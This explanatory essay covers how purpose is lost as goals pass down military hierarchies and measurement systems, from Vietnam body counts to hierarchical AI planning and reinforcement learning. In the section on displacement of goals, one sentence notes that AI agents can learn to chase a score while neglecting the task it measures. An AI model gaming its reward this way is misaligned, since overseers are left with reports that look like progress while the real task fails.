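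- He wrote his reports so that the original plan would no longer be enough. When a plan still works, a captain can serve the purpose by following it, even if he has never understood it.
- Some mismatches came from bad tactics and others may have been acceptable alternatives, so 15 failures to match are not 15 failures to pass on the purpose.
- He compared each captain only with the battalion commander. A captain might disagree with his battalion commander and serve the brigade's purpose better as a result, whereas the formula assumes that purpose only ever shrinks.

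The formula would have trouble even with better data, because it treats purpose as a quantity that shrinks slightly at each level. A single missing detail can matter more than everything else in the order. For example, the captain's order could keep almost every word of the brigade's but omit the deadline, "by Thursday".

The formula also assumes that information travels only downward and that nobody recovers what is lost. But the captain can radio his battalion commander and ask, "Do you want the hill or the bridge?" One answer restores most of what the written order left out. The battalion commander may also notice that the company hasn't moved and order it down. With such feedback, the total loss depends less on the number of levels than on how often people ask, how quickly somebody notices a mistake and whether there is still time to correct it. The formula is more accurate when the radios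 fail, which is also when the captain most needs the intent statement.

### What armies do about it

Armies that practise mission command have three main remedies, and researchers have tested them much less than armies rely on them.

One remedy is to tell subordinates the intent of the commander two levels up. American practice calls for this, and British doctrine says that officers should also be trained to command at least one level above their own. A captain would then read the brigade commander's words as well as the battalion commander's version of them. This halves the number of restatements, because each commander can work from the text written two levels above him. If each restatement loses 3% of what remains of the purpose, going from ten restatements to five reduces the total loss from 26.3% to 14.1%.

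That is only a calculation, and it assumes that officers understand a more distant commander as well as they understand their own. Klein's count of 8 statements out of 35 suggests that American commanders often didn't pass the higher goals on, at least in that part of the order. None of the experiments compared subordinates who had the higher intent with others who didn't, so nobody knows how much knowing it improves their decisions.

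Another remedy is for subordinates to brief their plans back to the superior, who can then correct any misunderstanding. If this caught two-thirds of the errors at each level, a 3% loss would become 1%, and the loss after ten levels would be 9.6%. But every company commander in Shattuck's experiment had briefed his order back, and about half of the responses still didn't match. The experiment had no group that skipped the briefing, so we can't tell whether it helped. It was probably of limited use for Shattuck's purposes, because a captain who briefs his plan shows that he understands what to do if things go as expected, and the intent statement is meant for when they don't.

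A superior could instead ask how subordinates would handle surprises. Molloy and colleagues built a prototype training program, ComITT, that does roughly this. Trainees write orders based on those of a higher headquarters, then the program changes the situation and they may revise them. Twice during the session they answer questions, such as what the commander's top three priorities are, and a trainer reviews the answers with them. Molloy reports that trainees seemed to find the program valuable. It doesn't measure whether they understood the intent any better; the trainer judges that.

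The third remedy is shared training, which is supposed to teach subordinates how their commander thinks. Armies have good reason to take it seriously because implicit intent is, by definition, left out of the order. A general with long experience of multinational forces told British researchers that mission command is likely to produce chaos among people who don't understand it, which is why coalitions tend to fall back on detailed orders.

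Time together may not be enough, though. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had worked for their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and he found no sign that those with more time matched more often. But he studied only 16 company commanders, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

In management research, *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates the effects of mentoring and of stronger ties between superiors and their direct subordinates in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. Such simulations can help compare remedies, but they assume, following Williamson, that control is lost between levels.

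In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tried shared training on 166 American soldiers in 49 teams. Each team's leader, acting as company commander, described a situation, asked "what if" questions, and discussed with the team why an answer did or didn't fit his intent. In one sample scenario, a soldier comes back from leave and reports seeing a comrade's wife flirting in a bar. The leader might ask what his subordinates would do, and what they would do differently if the comrade were about to go on leave.

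After a discussion of 45 to 75 minutes, the subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched the leader's significantly more closely than before, and 70% of the participants said that they had learned something about his intent. This is encouraging because soldiers can do the exercise over a meal with a folded card. But Orvis and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice, or from talking together for an hour on any subject. They also tested people straight after the session, which doesn't show whether the gain lasts. Some of the leaders were captains on a course whom the researchers had picked at random to lead their classmates, and a team that has just met has more to learn about its leader than a real company does.

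Researchers could run a better test by giving the training to a randomly chosen half of a group of real companies and waiting three months. They could then give every company Shattuck's two reports and ask the battalion commanders Hone's question about the results.

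## What happens when progress on each objective is measured?

Once subordinates are acting on their orders, the commander has to find out whether the plan is working. The American military has at various times found it hard to answer the question "Are we winning?", according to CNA (2014), an American research organisation. Attempts to answer it have grown into a formal practice called operations assessment, in which staffs collect figures on tasks and objectives and use them to decide what to do next. Superiors often use the same figures to judge the people who supply them, which causes much of the trouble with assessment.

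### A measure for each level

In the province with 60,000 displaced people, the engineers can report how many kilometres of road they have cleared of mines. That is a measure of performance, because it shows whether they did their task. The American count of Iranian missile sites struck in 2026 was also a measure of performance. To learn whether the road is open in the sense the planners meant, the staff needs a measure of effectiveness, such as the number of vehicles that use it, and it needs a separate measure for the aim.

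| Level | Intended result | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Engineers clear the mines | Kilometres cleared |
| Objective | The road opens | Lorries and buses per day |
| Political aim | Displaced people return and stay | Families still at home after a year |

Figures towards the bottom of the table take longer to obtain. An engineer can count kilometres every evening, but nobody can know for at least a year whether the families have stayed. An officer with a six-month command will leave before then, so he has a reason to focus on the kilometres.

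It is also harder to tell whether the plan caused the progress. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) gives an example from September 1918, when American officers in France congratulated themselves on driving the Germans out of the St Mihiel salient, a bulge in the front line. Prisoners' statements suggested that the Germans were already withdrawing when the Americans attacked. The plan may therefore not have caused the change it called for, but none of the staff officers questioned their tactics.

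Daddis, a US Army officer and historian, distinguishes a unit's effectiveness, meaning how well it fights, from an army's progress towards its larger goals. (His "effectiveness" is closer to what NATO measures as performance.) In Normandy in 1944, fighting well brought progress because capturing ground and killing Germans led to victory. In Vietnam it often didn't, and many senior officers failed to notice the difference.

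The American sociologist Robert Merton had described a related problem in 1940, which he called the displacement of goals. Officials who learn to follow rules strictly may come to value the rules for their own sake, even when following them defeats their purpose. A measure can replace a purpose in the same way, and AI agents can also learn to pursue a score and neglect the task it was meant to measure. If a general judges the engineers on kilometres cleared, they have a reason to start with the easy stretches and leave the two river crossings until last. Their reports would then accurately show more kilometres cleared every week while the road stayed closed.

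### The body count

In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, American leaders gave General William Westmoreland, their commander in Vietnam, a set of goals for the year. One was to kill or disable North Vietnamese soldiers and Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Officials used the term "crossover point" for the moment when losses would overtake replacements. To know how close it was, Westmoreland's headquarters needed to count the enemy's dead.

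Its rules allowed units to report a body as an enemy killed if the person was a male of fighting age or anyone else known to have carried arms. Read literally, this definition included an unarmed 25-year-old farmer. Units were not allowed to report probable kills.

Daddis describes how far the practice fell short of even these rules. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so two patrols could count the same one. Artillery often left remains that nobody could count, and some units counted canteens instead. After a siege in late 1965, the commander of an American camp refused to give a figure until he had looked outside the perimeter. By the time he reported 40 enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had announced five times as many.

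The size of the overall error is still in dispute. Defense Department analysts estimated 29% fewer deaths than the headquarters' count for 1966 and 34% fewer for 1967. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, thinks the count was probably off by no more than 15 or 20%. He argues that the largest share of the reported deaths came from artillery and bombing, which were assessed more carefully than infantry patrols. That is hard to reconcile with the officers Daddis quotes, who found deaths from artillery strikes especially difficult to count.

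The two historians agree about what the count did to units in the field. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest for its platoons called "Best of the Pack", with these scores:

- 10 points for each "possible" enemy body
- 100 points for each captured weapon of the kind that needs a crew
- 200 points for each captured tactical radio
- minus 500 points for each American killed

A platoon that lost one man therefore needed 50 bodies to make up the points. A platoon that spent the month guarding a village scored nothing if the enemy stayed away. A platoon lost no points for civilian deaths, and might gain some by reporting the dead as enemy.

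Officers had similar incentives. Most field commanders served for six or twelve months, which was too short to show much progress in village government but long enough to produce a body count. Defense Department analysts noted that overstating enemy losses carried no penalty, while a low figure could lead to sharp questions about American casualties.

Low body counts could make even a commander under no such pressure doubt his units. Colonel Donald Siebert's brigade was responsible for protecting a local area, and his division commander did not put undue emphasis on body counts. Siebert still wondered whether his battalions were too cautious when their counts stayed low. After a thorough review, he decided that they were doing their job and that the enemy was avoiding them. Another commander might have responded to the low counts by sending the battalions out to look for a fight.

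Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Division went much further in an operation called Speedy Express. According to Askonas, the division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. It is hard to believe that all the dead were fighters. Ewell was later promoted, even though the operation undid years of pacification, the effort to bring villages under the South Vietnamese government's control and win their support.

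Westmoreland's headquarters tracked more than 180 measures by Askonas's count, including figures on roads, defended hamlets and air sorties. Daddis wrote his study partly to correct the view that the army measured the wrong thing because it measured only one. The headquarters' officers never agreed which part of the war mattered most, so they had no basis for choosing among the figures. One briefing included the number of leaflets that aircraft had dropped, 167 million, but no analysis of whether anyone had changed sides after reading one.

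### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In the autumn of 1966, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked the CIA for a better way to measure pacification. The result, the Hamlet Evaluation System, started in January 1967. Each month, more than 250 American district advisers graded the hamlets in their areas, about 37 each on average, from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development. A computer then combined each hamlet's grades into one rating. Government officials lived in hamlets rated A, where the Viet Cong had gone and residents had the services they needed, but slept outside hamlets rated E.

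This was much better than counting bodies, because the advisers were at least grading the places that the government wanted to control. But Robert Komer, who took charge of American support for pacification that May, said that pacification essentially meant converting people to the government's side. The form mostly covered programmes and activities, and gave advisers little room to assess which side people supported.

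Most advisers could not easily have found out anyway. Few spoke Vietnamese, and they often heard only what local officials wanted them to hear. A village chief who expected the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans had good reason to be careful about what he told advisers.

The grades also tended to rise gradually. One lieutenant arrived within a month of an entire South Vietnamese platoon being destroyed near his hamlets. When he lowered the hamlets' security grades, several colonels summoned him to explain why. Another officer who had lowered a grade said it might be "a long time in hell" before he did it again. If superiors challenge only bad news, they remove the mistakes that make a hamlet look worse than it is and leave those that make it look better. The total will then be too optimistic even if every adviser starts out honest.

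Senior leaders had their own reasons for wanting good news. *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of assessment in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives assessment two functions: to show taxpayers how a war is going, and to guide the people running it. These functions can conflict. Between May and October 1967, the headquarters reported steady gains in the number of hamlets rated A before it was certain the data were accurate. Westmoreland wrote in his journal that optimistic distortion had plagued the war from the beginning. The White House ended the year with a publicity campaign about progress, and weeks later the enemy attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

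A different measure, a CBS News survey of South Vietnamese in March 1967, had already given reason for caution. In it, 48% of respondents thought their lives had become worse over the past year. People may not speak freely to pollsters in a war, but the survey was at least based on their own answers.

After the war, three-quarters of the American generals in one survey said that the hamlet system had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could have devised. They may have been right. Daddis doubts that any single reporting system could have evaluated such a complex programme accurately.

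### Afghanistan and the trouble with averages

Forty years later, American and allied staffs were again trying to turn local reports into a judgement about a whole campaign. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a RAND book, uses Vietnam and Afghanistan as its two main cases against centralised, quantitative assessment, in which people in the districts send figures upwards and a central staff combines them into ratings for the campaign. Small Wars Journal's announcement of the book (2012) describes an overreliance on aggregated quantitative data.

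Figures lose their local context as they move up the chain of command. A drop in attacks may mean that the insurgents have left a district, or that they control it so firmly that nobody fights them. An officer who lives there may know which, but if he reports only the number, the central staff will probably record the district as improving in either case.

Averaging causes a separate problem, even when every figure is accurate and everyone understands it. In the displaced families' province, managers rate each of the four lines of effort from 1 (failing) to 5 (complete). Headquarters averages the ratings and calls the campaign "on track" at 3.5 or above. But the families will go home only if every line reaches at least 3, which an average of 3.5 does not guarantee.

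| | Shelling | Disarmament | Road | Police and courts | Average | Can the aim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | No |
| Summer, if troops concentrate on disarmament | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 | No |
| Summer, if troops move to support the police | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | Yes |

In spring, three of the four lines of effort are going well and the campaign is officially on track, but the fourth is bad enough to keep every family in the camps. If the commander goes by the average, he will also make the mistake of concentrating on disarmament in the summer instead of helping the police, because only disarmament raises the average.

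Each rating in the table may itself be an average. If the police are rated 4 in eight of the province's ten towns and 1 in the other two, their overall rating is 3.4, which looks acceptable. But if three-quarters of the displaced families come from the two bad towns, the average across families is only 1.75 (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1).

Headquarters could report the lowest rating instead of the average. That works when the aim needs every line, but not when the lines are alternatives. If the ferry is running, the road can open even though the bridge beside it rates 1. So the staff has to know how the parts contribute to the aim before it can choose how to combine their ratings. Reporting the lowest rating would also put pressure on the manager of the worst line to report a 1 as a 3, a kind of pressure familiar to the advisers in Vietnam.

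Connable instead proposes "contextual assessment," which keeps information tied to the circumstances it came from. This should preserve the local officer's explanation for the drop in attacks. But it gives senior leaders much more to read and no single number to compare from month to month, and a president who has to make a decision may still ask for one.

The civilian side of the war had a similar difficulty. In *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021), the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for the rebuilding effort, examined how agencies had monitored and evaluated their contracts since 2001. The report covers single contracts and groups of contracts in sectors such as health and education. As its title suggests, a contractor can do the wrong thing perfectly, for example by building a clinic exactly as the contract requires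 in a district where nobody will pay the nurses.

A month later, as the Taliban took Kabul, the watchdog SIGAR published *What We Need to Learn* (2021), which drew seven lessons from twenty years of reconstruction. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the problems it identified included insufficient monitoring, the lack of a clear strategy, unrealistic timelines and projects that could not last. Better monitoring could have revealed earlier that a clinic had closed, but the reconstruction would still have lacked a clear strategy.

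### Effects-based operations

Some American planners wanted to go beyond counting and trace every action to its result. In effects-based operations, a staff starts with a change it wants in the enemy's behaviour or condition, works back to the actions that should cause it, and checks whether the change occurred. Supporters thought this would stop commanders from confusing activity with success.

The idea was especially popular in the US Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reports that airmen believed it could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq. They argued that if planners had started from the outcome they wanted, they would have had to consider how to reach it. General Tommy Franks instead planned only for the main combat phase in 2003.

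In August 2008 General James Mattis, a Marine who headed US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using the concept. His command influenced how all the American services trained and wrote doctrine, so the decision mattered well beyond his own headquarters. Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, lists nine objections. Most of them follow from two claims:

- War is too unpredictable for the method, because the enemy thinks and adapts. Staffs would need knowledge of him that they cannot get.
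- The attempt to get that knowledge pulls decisions up to large headquarters, which ask for ever more information and send down orders that subordinates can't understand.

Mattis still accepted that effects-based methods help with "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where engineers can calculate what a strike will do. He also kept periodic assessments of progress towards objectives. He excluded NATO's version of the approach from his criticism because it differed from the American one.

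Mattis's main example was Israel's war against Hezbollah in 2006. Some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks could paralyse an enemy with little need for ground troops, and many others could not understand the new terminology. Mattis grants that Israel's forces performed poorly for several reasons, so we can't tell from the war how much the concept contributed to the poor performance. Kosovo, another of his examples of the limits of air power, is more doubtful, because Yugoslav forces withdrew from the province in 1999 without a NATO ground invasion, although historians still argue about why.

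Supporters replied that Mattis had attacked a distorted version of the concept. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original principles neither required perfect intelligence nor discouraged initiative on the battlefield, and that people strayed from them when applying the concept. An article in Small Wars Journal predicted in November 2008 that the concept would survive the memo as a way of planning, and it did, at least in the Air Force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*, the service later prepared doctrine that strongly favoured an "effects-based approach to operations".

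The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Mattis was describing how staffs used the concept, and the reply in Armed Forces Journal concedes that they had applied it badly. His guidance is unfair as a criticism of the original idea, but he was responsible for headquarters as they actually worked. If a method repeatedly produces a mass of charts when ordinary staffs use it, a commander may reasonably drop it, even if its inventors intended something better.

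Mattis can't avoid predicting effects altogether, though. He wants orders that link ways and means to achievable ends, and any such link is a claim about cause and effect. An officer who seizes a bridge so that a division can cross is predicting that the division will be able to cross. But planners can predict only so far along the chain. They can be fairly sure that bombing a substation will cut off a city's electricity, but much less sure that people without electricity will turn against their government. If the staff draws the same kind of arrow for both steps on a chart, the commander may trust them equally.

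### What better measurement can repair

Better measurement could have fixed a good deal in Vietnam. Someone outside the chain of command could have checked the body counts. Askonas suggests that if headquarters had collected the count in total secrecy, it would have stayed useful, because nobody would have had a reason to inflate it or to pursue kills just to raise it. A headquarters can't keep the count secret in practice, but it can avoid promoting officers based on the figures they report.

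It could also have chosen figures closer to the purpose. At a RAND symposium in 1966, Major Robert Osborn, who had served in a northern province, proposed a simple indicator of success, whether villagers warn soldiers about mines on the road. A villager who gives a warning takes a risk for the government's side, so warnings are much closer to what Komer wanted to know than the state of the local school is. But if generals had ranked districts by the number of warnings, officers would soon have found ways to collect more.

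Even a perfect count of enemy dead would not have corrected the theory behind Westmoreland's crossover point. Askonas argues that the theory's biggest error was that the Americans greatly underestimated how many deaths the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could limit them by refusing to fight. A Defense Department study found that enemy forces lost large numbers of men only when they chose to stand and fight.

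Measurement can still help show that a theory is wrong, if somebody has written down beforehand what it predicts. If attrition was working, the enemy's strength should eventually have stopped growing. In August 1966 Westmoreland's headquarters estimated it at 282,000, up 52,000 from January, despite a reported 57,000 enemy deaths in the first half of the year. The strength estimates were uncertain, and some analysts thought the August figure was too low. But at the end of the year Westmoreland's chief intelligence officer still expected decisive results by the middle of 1967.

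The planners in the province could protect themselves by predicting, before the road opens, how many families will use it to go home, for example 500 within two months. If the buses run on time but are nearly empty, the staff will know that something is wrong with their theory of why people stay away, and somebody will have to go to the camps and ask people there why they haven't returned.

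## What do AI planning methods guarantee when they split a goal?

The province's planners can test their theory only by running the buses and counting the passengers. A planning program works from rules that people have written down about which smaller tasks make up a larger one and what each action changes, so researchers can prove what a finished plan guarantees. The guarantee is often narrower than the task's name suggests.

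### Planning from stored methods

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a program starts with a task and uses stored recipes, called methods, to replace it with smaller ones. It stops when only primitive actions remain, which can be carried out directly. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) reports that most practical planning systems of the previous fifteen years worked this way.

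Suppose a river is rising, and 40 people have to leave a village for a school across the valley. The emergency services have stored these methods:

| Task | Method | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the village | By road | The road is open | Bring the bus; take the residents to the school |
| Evacuate the village | By air | A helicopter is free | Land at the village; fly the residents to the school |
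| Bring the bus | From the depot | The bus is at the depot | Drive from the depot to the village |
| Take the residents to the school | In one trip | The bus is in the village | Load; drive to the school; unload |

Driving, loading and unloading are primitive actions with preconditions and effects of their own. For example, loading requires the bus and the residents to be in the same place, and its effect is that the residents are on the bus. The program then plans as follows:

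1. Its list contains one task, "evacuate the village". The road is open, so it applies the road method and replaces the task with two subtasks.
2. It replaces "bring the bus" with a drive from the depot. Since driving is primitive, it checks the precondition, adds the drive to the plan and records that the bus is now in the village.
3. It replaces "take the residents to the school" with loading, driving and unloading, and checks and adds each in turn.
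4. No tasks remain, so it returns a plan of four actions.

If the road were closed, the program would try the helicopter. If a precondition failed later, it would go back and look for another method.

These methods were meant to get residents out of reach of the water, but this year the flood will reach the school. The plan is still valid because every method fits the situation, every action is possible, and nothing in the table requires dry ground.

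In the standard definition of HTN planning, a task like "evacuate the village" has no effects and is only a name for whatever its methods do (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025, *ChatHTN*).

Erol and colleagues see advantages in this. A description of the final state can't properly express the task of building a house, because buying one also leaves a person with a house, or the task of making a round trip to New York, because the trip ends where it began. Stored methods also let the user rule out plans that reach the right result in an unacceptable way. In Erol and colleagues' example, a program that looked only for ways to get a traveller without a driving licence to New York might have the traveller learn to drive first.

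The same control can exclude a good plan. If a fishing crew offers to carry everyone to a dry hill, the program can't plan for this because none of its methods uses boats. So a plan's validity doesn't determine whether it serves the purpose.

The person writing a method can narrow the gap by adding conditions. The formal language of Erol and colleagues has a way to specify what must be true before or after a task, and a separate kind of task that succeeds only if a given condition holds at the end. The program would reject the school if someone had thought to include the condition "the residents are above the flood line". Without such a condition, the program does not check that the subtasks are enough to achieve the task above them, which is what the completeness test for a refinement is meant to establish.

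Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) prove in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* that their planning algorithm is sound and complete, so every plan it returns is a solution, and it can find a solution if there is one. A solution here is a plan that follows the methods and satisfies the written constraints, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a plan will satisfy a constraint someone forgot to write down.

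### Whether any plan exists

An emergency planner might also ask the program whether the stored methods can produce a plan at all. Erol and colleagues prove that no program can always answer this question. A long enough search will find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, and in general the person waiting can't tell which is the case. Computer scientists call the question undecidable, or more precisely semi-decidable, because the search can always confirm that a plan exists when one does.

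The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of letters. Methods can represent these rules because a rule replaces one symbol with others, just as a method replaces one task with others. Erol and colleagues set up two tasks, one for each of two grammars, and make their actions alternate. Each time the first task produces a letter, the second has to match it. A plan then exists only if the two grammars can produce the same string, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

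The result holds even if the world has only finitely many states and each method contains at most two subtasks in a fixed order. In ordinary planning, any route to a desired state will do, so the program never needs to visit the same state twice and can eventually rule out every possibility. But an HTN task may require returning to the same state repeatedly, as when a bus has to make ten round trips.

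The theorem covers arbitrary sets of methods, and sensible sets usually avoid the problem. If every task breaks down only into tasks at a lower level, as in the village and in RAND's strategies-to-tasks hierarchy, the program can expand a task only a limited number of times, and the question becomes decidable. It is also decidable if all tasks run strictly one after another. Erol and colleagues conclude that the hardest part of HTN planning is handling interactions between tasks, especially when their steps can be interleaved. The steps of parallel lines of effort can be interleaved in this way.

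*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that the question also becomes decidable if the program can insert actions that no method calls for. If its list of possible actions included sailing, it could then use the fishing boat. But whoever writes the methods would lose some of the control that Erol and colleagues value, and the plan might include unwanted steps, such as driving lessons for the traveller.

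### Outlines that a program cannot complete

Other programs plan in outline first and fill in the details later. They look for actions that bring about a stated condition, such as "the residents are at the school", but ignore some preconditions at first. For the village, a program might ignore fuel and produce the outline "drive, load, drive, unload". It would then restore the fuel precondition and add a stop at a petrol pump.

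Splitting a goal can save a great deal of work. Suppose the finished plan has eight actions, with ten choices at each step. A program that searches every sequence has 100 million to consider. A program that starts with a two-step outline has only 100. If it then expands each step into two, and each of those into two again, it solves two more problems of 100 possibilities each and then another four, for a total of 700 possibilities.

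*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under certain assumptions, outlines can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Two of these assumptions are that the program can solve each gap in the outline separately and never has to discard an outline.

Bacchus and Yang (1991) named the second assumption in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the program can complete every outline without going back to a higher level. They also found conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly.

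The village hierarchy lacks the property if the bus's tank is nearly empty and the only petrol pump is beyond a washed-out bridge. The road outline looks fine until the program restores the fuel precondition. The program then has to discard the outline and any detail it has added, and start again with the helicopter.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, work out what such failures cost. Let p be the chance that the program can complete a given outline at the next level, and B the number of ways to fill it in. Once the program has started down a dead end, the amount it has to explore grows by a factor of roughly p × B at each level. With 20 ways to fill in each outline, the results are:

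- If p is 0.02, the factor is 0.4, so dead ends die out quickly.
- If p is 0.25, the factor is 5, so there are about 125 times as many outlines to examine three levels down.
- If p is close to 1, a dead end can be very large, but the program seldom enters one.
- If p is exactly 1, the hierarchy has the downward refinement property and there are no dead ends.

The search is therefore hardest at middle values of p, where many outlines fail and each failure takes a long time to detect. Bacchus and Yang add that the low range is of little practical use, because outlines usually have so many possible refinements that p rarely falls below 1/B. In experiments with two planning programs, hierarchies in which most outlines failed sometimes made the search slower than it was without a hierarchy.

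A headquarters has a similar problem when it issues an objective that no unit can achieve. Suppose a division orders a brigade to reach a town by Tuesday and plans the movements of two other brigades around its arrival. The division has left the choice of route to the brigade's staff, who find that their lorries can't get there before Thursday. The division must then change its plan, and all three brigades must redo theirs.

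Bacchus and Yang found that hierarchies usually work better when the chance of completing an outline rises at more detailed levels, so that most failures happen early. For a headquarters, this would mean checking the scarcest resource, perhaps lorries, before planning the details.

A program always goes back when it can't complete an outline, but a brigade commander may instead send one platoon ahead in borrowed cars and report on Tuesday that the brigade has reached the town. He may fear being treated like the lieutenant in Vietnam who lowered his hamlets' grades.

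### The nearest door

Some programs learn how to do each subtask by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and penalties for its actions and gradually finds a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible. In Dietterich's (2000) *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends, and the program learns a policy for each.

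One of Dietterich's examples is a taxi that loses one point for every action and gains 20 when it delivers its passenger. In one case it needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick him up, seven moves to reach his destination and one action to set him down, so the trip is worth 20 − 10 = 10 points. MAXQ divides these 10 points into −1 for the first move, −1 for the pick-up and +12 for the rest of the trip. Dietterich proves that the parts add up to the total for every policy the hierarchy allows, so any loss must come from something other than this division.

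It comes from the measure used to train each subtask. Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in the left room of a two-room maze and has to reach a goal in the right room. The robot loses one point for every move. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door but 6 from the lower one. The programmer defines two subtasks, leaving the left room and going to the goal, and makes both doors equally good ways to leave.

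Take a starting position 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper.

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The robot learns to leave the room by the lower door because that is the quickest way out, and then takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Each subtask's solution is the best possible by its own measure, but the whole route is two moves longer than necessary.

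This policy is recursively optimal, which means that each subtask is done as well as possible by its own measure, given how the subtasks below it are done. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the robot could earn more reward overall, with the same division into subtasks, by leaving through the upper door.

Even hierarchical optimality depends on the division the programmer chose. If the programmer had forbidden the robot to move north in the left-hand room, it couldn't reach the upper door from this position. The best route within the hierarchy would then take 8 moves, although the maze contains a 6-move route.

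The robot makes the same mistake as the security officer who chose raids over patrols. Dietterich accepts this risk because a subtask is easier to learn and reuse when its solution doesn't depend on context. Once a robot has learned to leave a room, it can do so on the way to any goal without relearning.

Recursive and hierarchical optimality differ here because the subtask can end in more than one state. Dietterich thinks earlier researchers missed the problem because they had studied subtasks with a single end state. Military tasks nearly always have several. For example, a company that captures a hill may finish with plenty of ammunition or none, and the difference matters to whoever uses the company next.

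The remedy is to give the robot a value for each door. If leaving by the upper door scores −2 and leaving by the lower one scores −6, the robot compares −4 − 2 = −6 with −2 − 6 = −8 and chooses the upper door. But the programmer has to know these values, and they depend on the route that the robot hasn't yet learned. A program can start with estimates, then alternate between learning and correcting them. According to Dietterich, this converges on a hierarchically optimal policy but isn't always faster than solving the whole problem without a hierarchy.

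In practice, Dietterich gave every acceptable end point the same score and all the others a large penalty, such as −100. This worked very well on his test problems, but it would not help with the two doors, since both are acceptable.

A small mistake in defining a subtask can do far more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the subtask in the right-hand room as complete if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left-hand room. It then completes the first subtask by leaving that room again, and keeps completing the two subtasks in turn without ever reaching the goal.

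### Hiding the higher goal

In the maze, the programmer left the goal out of the subtask because he or she hadn't thought it necessary. Dayan and Hinton (1992) withheld the higher goal on purpose in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They built a hierarchy of "managers", each a small learning program that sets tasks for the one below. A lower manager doesn't need to be able to interpret its orders at first, and learns only to maximize its reward under the current order.

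The system follows two principles. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its subordinate for obeying, even if the order was a mistake. A subordinate that disobeys gets nothing, even if it achieves the manager's goal. Under "information hiding", a subordinate never learns what task its manager was given. An army that followed both principles would reward our captain for staying on the hill and wouldn't tell him about Thursday's river crossing.

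Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a 32-by-32 maze, which they repeatedly divided into quarters. A manager could order its subordinate to move to a neighbouring area or search the present one. The system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because many low-level moves served no useful order, but later it learned much faster. When the researchers moved the goal, a similar pattern followed, since the lower managers already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton advise care with the comparison because they made little effort to tune either system.

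Because of reward hiding, the lower managers could learn to cross the maze well before the top level had learned where the goal was. An army similarly trains its soldiers long before it knows which war they will fight.

The hierarchy also had drawbacks. In at least one square, the system learned to go north when south was better, because of how the researchers had divided the maze. They admit that a subordinate that knew the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every subordinate had to consider the whole problem, each would have as much to learn as a single program working alone, and the hierarchy would save no learning. Dietterich objects that the method suits only a specific kind of problem and doesn't converge on any well-defined optimal policy.

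Armies tell subordinates the intent of the commander two levels up, but Dayan and Hinton's managers don't receive the equivalent information. A captain can easily read one more paragraph, while the managers would have had to learn a separate response for every combination of higher and lower orders.

Sharing the overall goal isn't always better for learning programs either. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), a manager set subgoals for several workers acting at once. The workers did substantially better than programs that all received one shared reward, most clearly as the system grew. This depended on someone giving the manager an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

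### Checking an air campaign plan

*INSPECT*, by Valente, Gil and Swartout, describes an AI program of the same name that looked for faults in air campaign plans. Researchers at the University of Southern California built it in the 1990s with officers from Checkmate, an air force planning group at the Pentagon. The officers used the strategies-to-tasks approach and entered hundreds or thousands of linked objectives into a plan editor. INSPECT then returned a list of problems, with explanations and suggested corrections.

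It could detect faults such as these:

- An objective has nothing above it, or nothing below it that would carry it out.
- An objective has too many parents, which suggests that a parent is too general or that the planner drew extra links to show importance.
- The plan has no objective for one of the basic elements of air power in air force doctrine, such as protecting the force.
- The required timing of two or more objectives is contradictory.
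- No available aircraft is suitable for an objective.
- An objective is broader than its parent, for example when "gain air superiority in the west" leads down to "gain air superiority".

The officers had suggested these checks with novices in mind. To their surprise, INSPECT found faults in every plan they had written themselves. Valente and colleagues don't report how many plans they tested or how serious the faults were, and they offer no evidence that corrected plans produced better campaigns. Still, people clearly find it hard to keep a hierarchy of this size consistent by hand.

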